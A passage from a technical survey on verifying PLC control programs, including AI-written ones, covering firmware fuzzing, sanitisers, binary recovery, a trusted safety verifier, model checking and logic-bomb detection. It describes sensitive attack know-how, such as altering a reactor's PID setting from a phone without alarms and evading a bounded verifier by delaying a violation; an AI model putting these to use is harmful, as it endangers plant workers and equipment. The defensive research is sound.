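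Six years later, closed firmware is still an obstacle. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Driven Fuzzing Framework for Detecting Logic Instruction Bugs in PLCs*, tested the built-in instructions of six production PLCs from three vendors without a sanitiser. A language model wrote small programs that call the instructions in different orders and with different values. The researchers ran these programs on the physical controllers and monitored the logs, status lights and network connections. They looked for more than crashes because a failing instruction may instead stall the scan, disturb its timing or silently corrupt data.

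They found 19 bugs, four of them previously unknown, and several could force a PLC to shut down. On one Rockwell controller, a certain setting lets a stop command interrupt an unfinished motion command. The interruption corrupts a block of memory and crashes the controller, and the machine's axis halts short of its target. A fuzzer that tests only the user's source code would miss this error because it is in the firmware. An AI model could write an ordinary-looking program that calls the two commands in this order.

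### When stopping is the danger

AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first error it finds. This is harmless on a test server, but in a plant the equipment may keep following the last command it received. Chekole, Cheramangalath and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the War in Memory*, give the example of the raw-water tank in SWaT, which can overflow if the PLC goes down while the inlet valve is open and no command to close it arrives.

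How long the operators have to prevent an overflow depends on the tank. Suppose the controller in the earlier filling example stops when the water is at 1.50 metres, and the valve stays fully open. Tank A has half a metre left and overflows after 25 seconds, while Tank B overflows after 5 seconds. Stopping is the right reaction if the outputs switch off when the program stops and a spring then shuts the valve.

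Some machines have no position in which it is always safe to stop. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a factory testbed in which two robots take turns at a kiln. An emergency stop can prevent them from colliding, but a robot that stops abruptly while carrying a workpiece may drop it. A correct command can also come too late. In their simulated attack on a water system, the operator orders the inlet valve shut when the tank is 96 per cent full, but the valve takes about three seconds to close. The level keeps rising by about 1.5 percentage points a second, and the tank overflows.

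Skipping the faulty instruction, as Chekole and colleagues propose, keeps the controller running but can cause the same accident. They acknowledge that when the program skips an assignment, the variable keeps its old value. Suppose the filling program reads the water level with `Level := Readings[i]`, and `i` goes out of range when the water is at 1.20 metres and stays out of range. `Level` remains at 1.20, so the program never closes the valve. The researchers argue that a program with such an error was already flawed and that skipping the instruction does not make it worse. That may be true here, but the tank still overflows while the controller appears to be working normally.

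### The tank overflows without a report

AddressSanitizer reports nothing when the original filling program, which commands the inlet valve to close at 1.80 metres, is compiled with it and connected to tank B. In every scan, the program reads `Level`, compares it with a constant and, if the water is high enough, sets `InletValve` to FALSE. None of these steps involves an invalid memory access. The valve begins to close on time, but the water rises towards 2.06 metres and spills over the brim. The sanitiser would also report nothing if the constant were mistyped as 18.0, which would make even tank A overflow.

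A fuzzer does not help. The program has a single condition, so one reading below 1.80 and one above it cover every path, and the fuzzer could run indefinitely without a crash. An engineer could add an assertion that ends the test with an error if `Level` ever exceeds 2.00. But the fuzzer generates the readings itself, and closing the valve has no effect on them. It would eventually try 2.50 and trigger the assertion, however early the program closed the valve and whichever tank it was for.

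Assertions work better for rules about outputs, because the program computes its outputs itself. If a fuzzer makes the program command a motor to run forward and in reverse at once, the program has broken the rule, although the inputs that caused this may be impossible in the plant.

Sanitisers can help with physical safety because memory errors can cause physical harm too. A stray write can change a trip level or switch on an output, and the Rockwell bug shows that corrupted memory can stop a machine in the wrong place. Villa and colleagues add that an error inside the program's own memory can be more dangerous than one outside it, because the operating system does not intervene. A sanitiser can catch many such errors without a safety rule or a model of the equipment. Its reports are also nearly always right. Serebryany and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, after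 they fixed the few kinds they encountered. Fuzzing overnight with a sanitiser seems well worth doing for generated code that handles arrays, pointers or network messages.

We do not know how many hazards this would prevent in AI-written programs. Villa and colleagues used a language model to help connect programs to their fuzzer, but they did not measure how often AI-written control code contains memory errors. The rate probably depends on the task. A program made up of comparisons and on/off signals, like the one for the tank, has few places where a memory error could occur but many where a number could be wrong or a condition missing.

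## What can be recovered from a controller's binary

Fuzzing a separately compiled copy of a program leaves the vendor's binary untested. Checking that binary would cover the instructions the controller runs. Sometimes only the binary is available. Achamyeleh, Yu and colleagues point out in *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025) that many industrial sites run old PLCs without up-to-date source code. An attacker who replaces a program also rarely leaves the source behind.

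When an AI model has just written a program, the source is available. The reasons for checking its binary are that the compiler may change the program's behaviour, the vendor's precompiled libraries become part of it, and somebody may load the wrong file.

### Compilers that change the program

The bug that Villa and colleagues found in the RuSTy compiler affected loops that count down. Their example begins like this:

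```
FOR a := 0 TO 10 BY -1 DO
```

A loop with a negative step should continue only while its counter is at or above the end value. If the counter starts at 0 and the end value is 10, the body should never run. RuSTy generated a "less than or equal" test instead of "greater than or equal", and the body ran once.

One extra pass through a loop can corrupt memory. Suppose a program clears a list of readings with `FOR i := Count TO 1 BY -1`. When the list is empty, the miscompiled program still runs the loop body with `i` at 0 and writes to the memory just before the list, which might hold a trip level. A reviewer would find no error in the source because the compiler introduces it. The bug made at least six functions in the OSCAT library vulnerable. RuSTy's developers fixed it in June 2024, two months after it was reported. It did not occur with other PLC compilers.

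In *K-ST*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors systematically. They wrote an executable definition of Structured Text, ran programs both under this definition and through the compiler of OpenPLC, the open-source controller, and compared the final value of every variable. They also altered the programs at random, for instance by swapping a plus for a minus. They found five bugs and nine functional defects in the compiler, all previously unknown.

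Compilers can also differ without any of them being wrong, because the language standard leaves some behaviour undefined. In three commercial compilers the team examined, `MOD` returns a negative remainder when the number being divided is negative. A program that steps backwards through ten stored readings with `(i - 1) MOD 10` would get −1 when `i` is 0, although its author may have expected 9. A source checker that evaluates the expression as 9 would miss that the program reads outside its array.

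Nobody can infer from this how often Siemens's or Rockwell's compilers make mistakes, because their code is closed. K-ST's results matched those of the commercial compilers on the 509 real programs it could run. That suggests errors in ordinary code are uncommon, although the team also used this agreement to validate K-ST.

### From bytes to control logic

An analyst who has only the binary of the tank-filling program must first find the code. An ordinary executable file has a header that shows where the code is, but version 3 of Codesys packs programs into a container without one. The tool PLC-BinX (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scans such a file at every fourth byte for the instructions that typically open a function. It then reads forward to an instruction that returns to the caller, and treats everything in between as one function.

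Next, a disassembler turns the bytes into processor instructions. In simplified form, the filling program might come out like this:

```
load a from address 28CFEC00
load b with the constant 3FE66666
compare a and b as floating-point numbers
if a is less than b, jump to END
store 0 at address 28CFD800
END
```

The tool then recovers the control flow, the order in which instructions can run. It splits each function into blocks at the jumps and records which blocks can follow which. This program has two paths, one that stores the 0 and one that skips it. Calls between functions can be harder to trace. In version 2 of Codesys, a program looks up the address of each function in a table that the controller fills in at start-up, so the file doesn't contain the finished table. *ICSREF* (Keliris and Maniatakos, 2018) solves this by using angr to execute only the start-up routine, then reading the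 completed table from the simulated memory.

The last step is to separate the control logic from the code that the compiler and runtime add. PLC-BinX starts from the main program, which it recognises by name, and follows its calls. The averages show how little of a binary comes from the engineer:

| Platform | Binaries | Control-logic functions per binary | Other functions per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
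| Codesys v3 | 555 | 2.13 | 396 |
| GEB | 617 | 3.31 | 1,222 |
| OpenPLC v2 | 619 | 2.93 | 961 |
| OpenPLC v3 | 640 | 3.04 | 1,079 |

Each platform needs its own version of this work. Keliris and Maniatakos had to work out the undocumented Codesys v2 format by compiling small programs and comparing the results. Their tool, ICSREF, could then process an average binary of 310 kilobytes in 58 seconds. They ran it on 266 binaries and checked one program from each author against its source, and the recovered structure matched every time. PLC compilers made this easier because they optimise very little, so every function began and ended with the same instructions.

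Recovery from the newer Codesys format is less complete. Jia and colleagues checked 100 files by hand and found that PLC-BinX had recovered 272 of the 317 functions they expected. The compiler may have merged some of the missing ones into other functions, but the team could not confirm this because Codesys is closed-source.

### What compilation removes

The disassembled filling program no longer contains the variable names `Level` and `InletValve`. Some function names survive on the newer platforms, and PLC-BinX depends on them, but an analyst cannot count on finding variable names. Types disappear too. The constant 3FE66666 is 1.80 as a floating-point number and 1,072,064,102 as an integer, and only the comparison instruction shows which one the program uses.

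Linking an address to a physical device is harder still. On the WAGO controller that Keliris and Maniatakos studied, a program reads sensor values from one range of addresses and sets actuators by writing to another. The two addresses in the example lie in those ranges. The binary does not identify the ranges, so the researchers got them from configuration files in the vendor's development software. Even with the ranges, an analyst knows only that the program sets some output to 0 when some input reaches 1.80. The analyst would need the wiring diagram to learn whether that output leads to a valve or a fan, and the sensor's configuration to learn whether 1.80 is in metres.

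Keliris and Maniatakos staged an attack by installing ICSREF on a smartphone and connecting it to a PLC that controlled part of a simulated chemical plant. The phone downloaded the binary and found the calls to a PID controller, a standard routine that steers a measured value towards a target. It then raised one of the routine's settings and loaded the altered program onto the PLC. By the step times they give, the whole process took under seven minutes. The reactor's pressure settled at about 2,350 kilopascals instead of 2,800, which made the plant less profitable but set off no alarms. The researchers could find and change the setting using the binary, but they needed the simulated plant to learn what the change did to the reactor.

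### Recognising what a program is for

Some researchers have trained machine-learning models to recognise a program's purpose from its binary. Achamyeleh and colleagues built PLC-BEAD, a public collection of binaries for this task. They compiled 729 Structured Text programs from the OSCAT library for the four platforms in the table. Some programs did not compile on every platform, so the collection has 2,431 binaries. They sorted the programs by hand into 22 categories, such as "Time and Date" or "Sensors". They labelled a program with several functions by its main one, so a text-handling program with a small timer counts as text handling.

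PLC-BinX identified the toolchain, meaning the compiler and runtime that produced a binary, correctly every time. On the 22 categories it reached an F1 score of only 49.18 per cent. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the binaries given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the binaries deserving a label that get it:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
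```

For example, PLC-BinX found 27 of the collection's 40 "Sensors" binaries, a recall of 67.5 per cent. But its precision was 27.55 per cent, so it must have labelled 98 binaries as "Sensors", 71 of them wrongly. The F1 for this category is 39.13 per cent. The overall score, an average over the categories weighted by their size, was only 34.43 per cent on Codesys binaries.

With 22 categories, 49 per cent is far better than guessing and a large advance on the earlier method. Achamyeleh and colleagues had reported 42 per cent accuracy for a model that reads raw bytes. Jia and colleagues retested that model, keeping all binaries compiled from the same source program together so that no program appeared in both the training and the test data. Its F1 fell to 4.90 per cent. The model had probably learned to recognise particular programs more than kinds of program.

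Even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of safety, since tanks A and B run the same binary. PLC-BinX also replaces numbers in the instructions with placeholders before it classifies them, so it could not distinguish a version that closes the valve at 18.0 metres from one that closes it at 1.80. Jia and colleagues list verifying safety properties among the tasks that their evaluation leaves out.

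A newer tool from the same group tries to match a binary to its source file instead of identifying its purpose. In *PLC-Bin2Src*, published in September 2026, Jia, Duan and colleagues compare the operations, calls and surviving names in a binary with those in a set of candidate source files. The right file ranked first for 95.89 per cent of 2,358 binaries and in the top five for 99.66 per cent. The right file was always among the candidates, which made the test somewhat easier.

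This could help an engineer identify which library functions a supplier's compiled component contains. It is much less useful for confirming that a binary comes from the exact source that someone checked. The tool treats most constants as interchangeable and drops numbers from the ends of names, so it confused `STACK_32` with `STACK_16`. The filling program with 18.0 in place of 1.80 would probably still match the approved source very closely.

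### A verifier in front of the controller

Checking a safety rule requires working out what the recovered instructions do. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* describes a device that McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues built for this in 2014. The Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV) ran on a Raspberry Pi between the plant's network and the PLC. It intercepted all new programs and passed on only those that satisfied rules supplied by engineers.

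TSV starts from Siemens' version of Instruction List, the assembler-like language. One such instruction can silently change several status bits that later instructions depend on. TSV therefore translates the program into an intermediate language that spells out every effect. It then uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of input values and produces formulas instead of numbers. McLaughlin and colleagues illustrate this with a short program, which looks like this in Structured Text:

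```
IF Input > 10 THEN
    Input := Input / 2;
END_IF;
Output := Input + 6;
```

Suppose the rule is that `Output` must never exceed 12. Trying every 32-bit input would take more than four billion runs, but symbolic execution only has to analyse the two paths. For inputs above 10, the output is 6 more than half the input, which breaks the rule when the input exceeds 12. For inputs of 10 or less, the output is 6 more than the input, which breaks the rule when the input exceeds 6. TSV links such results over successive scans into a graph, merges equivalent states, and passes the graph to a model checker.

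The researchers tried it on six programs, with rules such as these:

- Two crossing streets never have a green light at the same time.
- An assembly arm does not come down until the conveyor belt has stopped, and the belt does not move while the arm is down.
- A sorting machine never extends more than one arm at once.
- The output of a PID controller never exceeds a fixed value.

The researchers also added code to the traffic-light program that turned both lights green after one normal cycle. TSV found the violation and returned the timer values that led to it. The researchers then replayed the program with those values and found the instruction that switched on the second green light.

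These are mostly output rules. The one about the belt is closest to a plant rule, but TSV has no model of a belt. It can check that the program has switched the motor off or that a sensor reports a standstill, but not whether the belt coasts for a second after the motor stops. TSV also checks both the case where a timer has finished and the case where it has not, whatever the timer's setting, so a program that waits three seconds for the belt to stop gets the same result as one that waits a tenth of a second.

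With a limit of ten scans, a check took less than three minutes on average, but the time rises steeply with the limit. For the traffic lights, building the graph for 14 scans took 2 minutes on a desktop computer and 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi. A malicious program could evade a 14-scan check by counting to 15 before it breaks a rule. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest rejecting any program that can go through more than 14 different outputs without repeating itself, and raising the limit where a plant legitimately needs more. TSV also does not protect against forged sensor readings or compromised firmware.

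McLaughlin and colleagues call TSV a binary analysis tool. Keliris and Maniatakos object that it analyses Instruction List, which is not the machine code that a processor executes. Their objection matters less for Siemens controllers. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on control logic and defences against them, analysts can convert Siemens binaries back into Instruction List with an open-source library. The survey found fewer studies that model PLC programs from the binary than from the source. Jia and colleagues mention a more recent system, VoICS, that applies formal verification to PLC binaries.

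### Other ways to trust the binary

An engineer who has the source code can check it instead of the binary, and then establish that the binary does the same thing. Tools for checking the source are available. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) reports that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, released its checker for Siemens code as open source in September 2020. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents another open-source tool, which accepts ladder diagrams as well as Structured Text.

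With a verified compiler, whatever is proved about the source's behaviour would also hold for the binary, because such a compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output behaves as the source does. CompCert is a verified compiler for C. *On Formal Reasoning on the Semantics of PLC using Coq* (2013) announced work on a verified translation from Instruction List to C that would build on CompCert, but PLC vendors do not appear to offer a verified compiler for their own controllers. Garcia and colleagues can generate PLC code from a proven model of program and plant while preserving the proof, but the vendor's compiler still has to translate that code.

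Translation validation proves, after each compilation, that the binary matches its source, without changing the compiler. The proof needs exact definitions of both the source language and the binary format. K-ST defines Structured Text, and *K-ESBMC* (2026) defines ladder diagrams, with the aim of checking the translations that a verifier makes. The binary side would also need definitions of the vendor's closed format and its runtime's behaviour, so translation validation is not available for most industrial controllers. As a weaker check, engineers can already run the same inputs through a reference definition such as K-ST and through the real controller, and compare the outputs. A difference exposes an error somewhere, but agreement covers only the inputs they tried.

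A reproducible build takes less work than the other options. Two people separately compile the checked source with the same compiler version and settings, then compare their files byte by byte with the one on the controller. If all three are identical, nobody has swapped or altered the program since the check. A compiler bug would go unnoticed, because it would appear in every copy.

This requires a compiler that always produces the same file from the same source, and a way to read the program back from the PLC. Keliris and Maniatakos's work on ICSREF is encouraging on both points, at least for Codesys v2. They found that a library function always compiled to the same sequence of operations, although they did not test whether whole files came out identical. They could also download the program from the controller using a phone. The comparison must cover the whole file or use a cryptographic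 hash, because Codesys v2's own checksum only adds up the bytes. Swapping two bytes leaves it unchanged, and Keliris and Maniatakos could easily recalculate it for their altered program.

With current tools, a sensible routine for AI-written code would be to verify the source, compile it with the vendor's compiler, test the resulting binary on a real controller, and keep the binary's hash to compare with what later runs in the plant. The tests might catch a compiler error, and the hash would reveal a substituted file.

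## Static analysis and model checking of control programs

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can cover sensor readings that no tester thought of. The methods differ in how much of the program's behaviour they analyse. A pattern scanner looks for code that resembles known mistakes. Abstract interpretation computes the range of values each variable could take, and model checking explores every state the program can reach.

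### Pattern scanners

A pattern scanner compares a program's text or structure with a list of coding rules and known weaknesses. A list for Structured Text could include divisions by a number that might be zero and loops that wait for an input to change, which would catch the endless filling loop. Scanning is quick and needs no information about the machine. Programmers of ordinary software have many such tools. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 static analysers for security alone. PLC programmers seem to have fewer. In *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) mention IEC-Checker, which analyses programs in the PLCopen XML exchange format but does not verify safety rules.

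*ESBMC-PLC* (2026), an October paper by the same researchers, describes a bug of the kind scanners typically catch, in a stairwell-light program supplied with a commercial PLC board. Each button press should toggle the light. One instruction switches a variable on if it is off, and the next switches it off if it is on. Both run in the same scan cycle, so the second immediately undoes the first, and the button never turns the light on. The researchers' verification tool, also called ESBMC-PLC, warns about any variable that two such instructions can change in one scan cycle.

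A program that triggers a warning like this may still be correct. Many correct programs deliberately switch a variable on in one place and off in another, so that the later instruction overrides the earlier one. Scanners also miss mistakes that look normal. If the filling program closes its valve at 18.0 metres instead of 1.80, a scanner has no basis for flagging the error, because both are ordinary numbers.

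### Computing ranges of values

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler description, often a range, and works out how each instruction changes it. Suppose a program stores its last ten level readings in an array with positions 0 to 9, and `i` starts at 0:

```
i := i + 1;
IF i > 9 THEN
    i := 0;
END_IF;
Readings[i] := Level;
```

After one scan `i` is between 0 and 1, and after two it is between 0 and 2. To avoid repeating this for thousands of scans, the tool then assumes that `i` could be any number from 0 upwards. The `IF` statement resets everything above 9, so the range at the end of the scan is 0 to 9. Another scan from that range gives 0 to 9 again, so the range holds in every scan and the program never writes outside the array. A sanitiser could have confirmed this only for the runs that somebody tried.

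The simplification also causes false alarms, because separate ranges do not record how variables are related. If a program can switch on each of two motor outputs, each has the range "TRUE or FALSE", and the tool cannot rule out that both are TRUE at once. More detailed descriptions can record such relations but take more computing time. Engineers can also apply the method before the code exists. *A Control Flow based Static Analysis of GRAFCET using Abstract Interpretation* (2023) analyses GRAFCET, a graphical notation for specifying what a PLC should do.

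### Why perfect analysis is impossible in general

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. A general analyser must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss an error or fail to answer, however well it is engineered. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a `WHILE` loop, which any scanner can decide.

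The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A PLC program has a fixed number of variables of fixed size, so it has a finite number of states. A checker could in principle visit them all, but in practice there may be far too many. A 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values, and two of them have over four billion combinations. *ESBMC-PLC+*, a separate paper from June 2026, includes a traffic-light program with eight timers, each of which can hold 32,768 values. Together the timers have about 10<sup>36</sup> combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>19</sup> years.

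Researchers call this growth state explosion. Model checkers reduce it by handling many states together. Some store sets of states in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. Others turn the check into a formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the formula or proves that there are none. One formula can cover all 65,536 values of a 16-bit integer, but solvers still run out of time on difficult formulas.

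### The scan cycle as a loop

To check a control program, a model checker needs to represent the sensors as well as the code. The usual translation turns the scan cycle into a loop:

```
give every variable its initial value
repeat forever:
    give every input an arbitrary value
    run the program once
    check the rule
```

"Arbitrary" means that the checker must consider every value the input's type allows in each scan, regardless of the input's value in the previous scan. A proof therefore covers every possible sequence of readings, including those from a broken sensor. The check comes at the end of the scan because many controllers send outputs to the hardware only then.

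If the rule can fail, the checker returns a counterexample, a scan-by-scan list of input values that leads to the violation, which engineers can replay. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that CERN's checker, PLCverif, can save these values in a file for a simulator or a real PLC.

### Proving a motor interlock

This program runs a motor forward or in reverse until somebody presses a stop button:

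```
Forward := (ForwardButton OR Forward)
           AND NOT StopButton AND NOT Reverse;
Reverse := (ReverseButton OR Reverse)
           AND NOT StopButton AND NOT Forward;
```

The output rule is that `Forward` and `Reverse` must never both be TRUE at the end of a scan. If `Reverse` is TRUE at the end of a scan, the second statement made it TRUE, which is possible only if `Forward` was FALSE at that moment. Nothing changes `Forward` afterwards, so it is still FALSE when the scan ends. This argument does not depend on the buttons, earlier scans or the machine the motor drives, so the rule always holds.

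Now delete `AND NOT Forward` from the second statement. A model checker finds a violation in the first scan:

| | ForwardButton | ReverseButton | StopButton | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | FALSE | FALSE |
| Scan 1 | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |

The first statement runs while `Reverse` is still FALSE, so it switches `Forward` on. The second statement no longer checks `Forward` and switches `Reverse` on as well. Pressing forward and then reverse has the same effect in the second scan. In either case the first statement switches `Forward` off in the next scan, so the overlap lasts only one scan and a tester watching the motor could easily miss it.

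Deleting `AND NOT Reverse` from the first statement instead does not break the rule, because the proof never used that term. But if somebody now presses the forward button while the motor runs in reverse, the program switches one output off and the other on in the same scan. The heavy switches that these outputs control take some milliseconds to move, so the reverse switch may still be closed when the forward one closes. The program could then cause the short circuit that the rule was meant to prevent, even though it obeys the rule. An engineer could add another output rule that requires a pause between the two directions, but would need to know how quickly the switches move to choose the length of the pause.

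The order of the statements matters too. *ESBMC-PLC* reports that a benchmark had wrongly labelled a textbook's forward and reverse interlock as faulty. The label came from a translation in which each rung, or line of the ladder diagram, used the other output's value from the previous scan. On a PLC, the second rung reads the value that the first rung just wrote, so the program is safe. The researchers corrected the label after their tool proved the program safe, and a second check using a different translation confirmed the result.

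### Proofs that need more than one scan

Bounded model checking looks for violations over several scans by writing out the loop a fixed number of times and using a solver to check whether the rule can fail within them. The Trusted Safety Verifier's limit of ten or more scans served a similar purpose. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) points out that the method finds errors up to the chosen depth but does not prove there are none beyond it.

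Induction can cover an endless loop. In ordinary induction, the checker shows that the rule holds after the first scan, and that whenever it holds after one scan it also holds after the next. In k-induction, the checker may assume more. If P(n) means that the rule holds after scan n, it has to prove two things:

```
base case:       P(1), ..., P(k) hold in every run from the start
inductive step:  if P(n), ..., P(n+k-1) hold, so does P(n+k)
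```

Suppose a batch counter starts at 0, rises by one in each scan and returns to 0 after 5:

```
IF Count = 5 THEN
    Count := 0;
ELSE
    Count := Count + 1;
END_IF;
```

The rule that `Count` never equals 7 is true, but one-step induction cannot prove it. The inductive step must hold for every value that satisfies the rule, including 6, even though the real counter never reaches 6. The program goes from 6 to 7, so the step fails.

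Two-step induction succeeds. The base case covers the first two scans, which set `Count` to 1 and then 2. For the inductive step, the checker looks for three consecutive values of which only the last is 7. The middle value would have to be 6, but no value leads to 6 because 5 leads to 0. The sequence therefore cannot exist, and the rule always holds.

A small change makes the method fail. Suppose the counter advances only when a sensor detects an item. `Count` could then stay at 6 for any number of scans and move to 7 when an item arrives. However large k is, `Count` can be 6 in all the assumed scans, so the step always fails even though the rule is true. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) calls k-induction "sound but incomplete" for this reason, meaning that its proofs are correct but it cannot prove every true rule.

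The remedy is to prove a stronger fact first, here that `Count` always lies between 0 and 5. One-step induction is enough to prove this, because each value in that range either stays the same or changes to another value in the range. `Count` therefore never reaches 7. Abstract interpretation can often supply such facts. In *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) automatically add linear relations between variables to each part of the proof. They report that this makes induction more effective on embedded software.

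Tools also implement k-induction differently. According to *ESBMC-PLC*, after a correction, the inductive step of the model checker ESBMC proves only rules that a single scan preserves from any state. If so, ESBMC would return "unknown" even for the simpler batch counter. NuSMV, one of the checkers that PLCverif can use, instead computes the states reachable from the initial state, so it would find the values 0 to 5 and stop.

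The researchers measured the difference on programs in which two counters count the same pulses and should always agree. Their tool found every error they had planted, in one case after 47 scans, but proved none of the correct versions, while PLCverif with NuSMV proved them all. An "unknown" verdict is therefore no reason to trust or reject a program.

### PLCverif at CERN and GSI

PLCverif lets engineers express rules by filling in sentence patterns, without writing logical formulas. One pattern requires that whenever one condition, such as `Forward`, holds at the end of a scan, a second condition, such as `NOT Reverse`, holds too. The tool translates the program into a graph of its possible steps, removes the parts that cannot affect the rule, and passes the rest to one of four model checkers.

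In 2022 PLCverif supported only part of Siemens' languages. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported that it covered 40 per cent of the instructions in SCL, Siemens' version of Structured Text, for older controllers and 25 per cent for newer ones, not counting basic arithmetic and logic. They considered this enough for most programs written at CERN. Some projects were still too large to check whole. In such cases, an engineer can treat the program's modules as if they could output anything. If a safety rule holds under that assumption, it also holds for the real program. If it fails, the engineer has to restore the modules' code one by one until the violation disappears or turns out to be real.

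CERN has used the tool on the system that protects personnel at its SPS accelerator. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* that the accelerator's configuration changes often and that the safety rules must hold for every possible configuration. Model checking suits this problem because the checker can treat the configuration settings as extra inputs that can take any value.

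CERN has also verified a program for GSI, a German laboratory that needed a system to keep people out of areas exposed to particle beams and radiation at its FAIR accelerator. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) report in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* that engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. They know of no earlier case in which one organisation entrusted another with verifying a complete safety-critical PLC project.

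The program used Siemens functions whose code is secret, so the verifiers had to build replacements. They ran each function in Siemens' simulator, recorded its inputs and outputs cycle by cycle, and wrote a version that PLCverif could read. They used PLCverif to prove that this version reproduced the recordings. One of these functions, `FDBACK`, raises an error when a device's feedback signal fails to match its command in time. Its replacement took about 100 lines of code and six recordings of 25 cycles each. A replacement could still differ from the original in a situation nobody simulated, which would make any proof about the whole program unreliable.

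The teams corrected the discrepancies they found until the program matched the formal requirements. They don't say how many errors were in the code. Across CERN's verification projects, the most common problem was incomplete requirements rather than faulty programs. For example, one requirement might be that an output turns on when one signal is TRUE, and another that it turns off when a second signal is TRUE, with neither covering the case where both are TRUE. A programmer or an AI model would have to guess what to do in that case, and model checking could not show whether the guess was right.

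### The ESBMC-PLC tools

A group at the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas has built several research tools that connect PLC languages to ESBMC. *ESBMC-PLC+*, presented in June, describes one that accepts ladder diagrams in text or graphical form, and Structured Text, which the open-source compiler MATIEC first translates into C. The tool does not accept function block diagrams, sequential function charts or Siemens' own dialects. In a test on 18 programs, it proved 11 safe and found violations in the other seven, as the researchers had expected.

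One of the violations seems to come from a mistake in the rules. The program starts motor A, waits for a timer, then switches A off and motor B on, as its description says it should. The first rule is that A and B must never run together, and the tool proved that the program follows it. The second is that B must never run while A is off. The tool found a violation of this rule, which the paper calls a real safety defect. Both results are correct, but together the two rules forbid B from ever running. AI models could make the same kind of mistake when they write the rules.

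When engineers change an existing program, they can check it against the old version instead of a written rule. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar, 2025) presents a method for checking whether the new version of a sequential function chart keeps all the behaviour of the old one, and tests it on 80 programs from the OSCAT library. The method could help when an AI model modifies code that already works, but it would miss any fault carried over from the old version.

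The June paper claims a large speed advantage. On programs with two timers, ESBMC-PLC+ took less than 0.2 seconds, while the model checker nuXmv took 85 to 88 seconds using binary decision diagrams. On the traffic lights with eight timers, nuXmv reached the 120-second limit without an answer. The researchers presented this as a comparison with the engine inside PLCverif, but they used their own translation and did not run PLCverif. When they ran PLCverif with NuSMV for *ESBMC-PLC* in October, no check on the main benchmark took more than 2 seconds. Only 17 of the benchmark's 207 programs contained timers, counters or similar blocks, so this result doesn't show how well PLCverif handles timers. But it does show that the June figures are a poor guide to PLCverif's speed on ordinary programs.

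The October tests covered 241 ladder programs, many of them variants of one another:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 127 |
| Violation found | 90 |
| Refused as unsupported | 17 |
| "Safe" only if an arithmetic overflow is ignored | 7 |

The median check took 0.031 seconds. No verdict disagreed with the benchmark's current labels, and the tool agreed with PLCverif on all 207 programs where the researchers compared the two. These are good results, but the researchers wrote 217 of the 241 programs themselves. Of the 413 ladder programs they collected from GitHub, mostly teaching and hobby projects, the tool accepted only 115 (28 per cent). It rejects programs with a comparison in the path that switches an output, so it would presumably reject the ladder version of the tank-filling program, which compares the level with 1.80.

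It is much better for a tool to refuse a program than to translate part of it without warning. Dantas and colleagues found that an earlier version of their tool read graphical ladder diagrams without reporting an error but translated none of their logic, so every variable stayed at its initial value. A rule such as "the pump runs only when the pool is low" then held because the pump never ran, and the tool reported "safe". The newer version checks whether the situation each rule covers can ever occur. Of 207 rules, it found two that covered situations that could not occur.

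Proofs about timing hold only if the controller keeps to its schedule. For a single timer, the October tool can prove that an output responds within a certain number of milliseconds, provided the duration of each scan stays within a stated range. In one experiment, the researchers let a scan take 40 milliseconds on a controller that was supposed to finish one every 10. A response with a proved limit of 50 milliseconds then took 80. A press ram moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.5 centimetres in the extra 30 milliseconds.

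### Finding deliberately harmful logic

Some of the hardest faults to find are ones that somebody has planted. Deliberately harmful logic can stay inactive throughout ordinary testing, so it is a good test of whether model checking finds what other tests miss. In July 2026 the same group published *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, which measures this on programs that model water treatment:

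| Test set | Harmful programs | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection by other researchers | 30 | 30 |
| Programs modelled on the SWaT plant, first release | 150 | 149 |
| Later version with nonlinear arithmetic | 150 | 73 |

Ladder programs often use function blocks, which are reusable components with their own code and memory. Existing ladder verifiers, including the group's own, left out the code inside these blocks, so the researchers first had to fix the translation. Without that code, the harmful and harmless programs in the public collection were practically identical after translation, and no rule could distinguish them. With the code included, the tool detected all 30 harmful programs, proved 29 of the 30 harmless ones safe, and was inconclusive on the last.

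The score of 149 depends on a configuration that approximates instructions the tool cannot translate exactly. This configuration raised no false alarms on that set but wrongly flagged one harmless program from the public collection. A stricter configuration, which leaves such instructions out, detected only 75 of the 150. Its "safe" verdicts can be wrong if the omitted instructions contain the fault, even though the study calls this configuration "sound".

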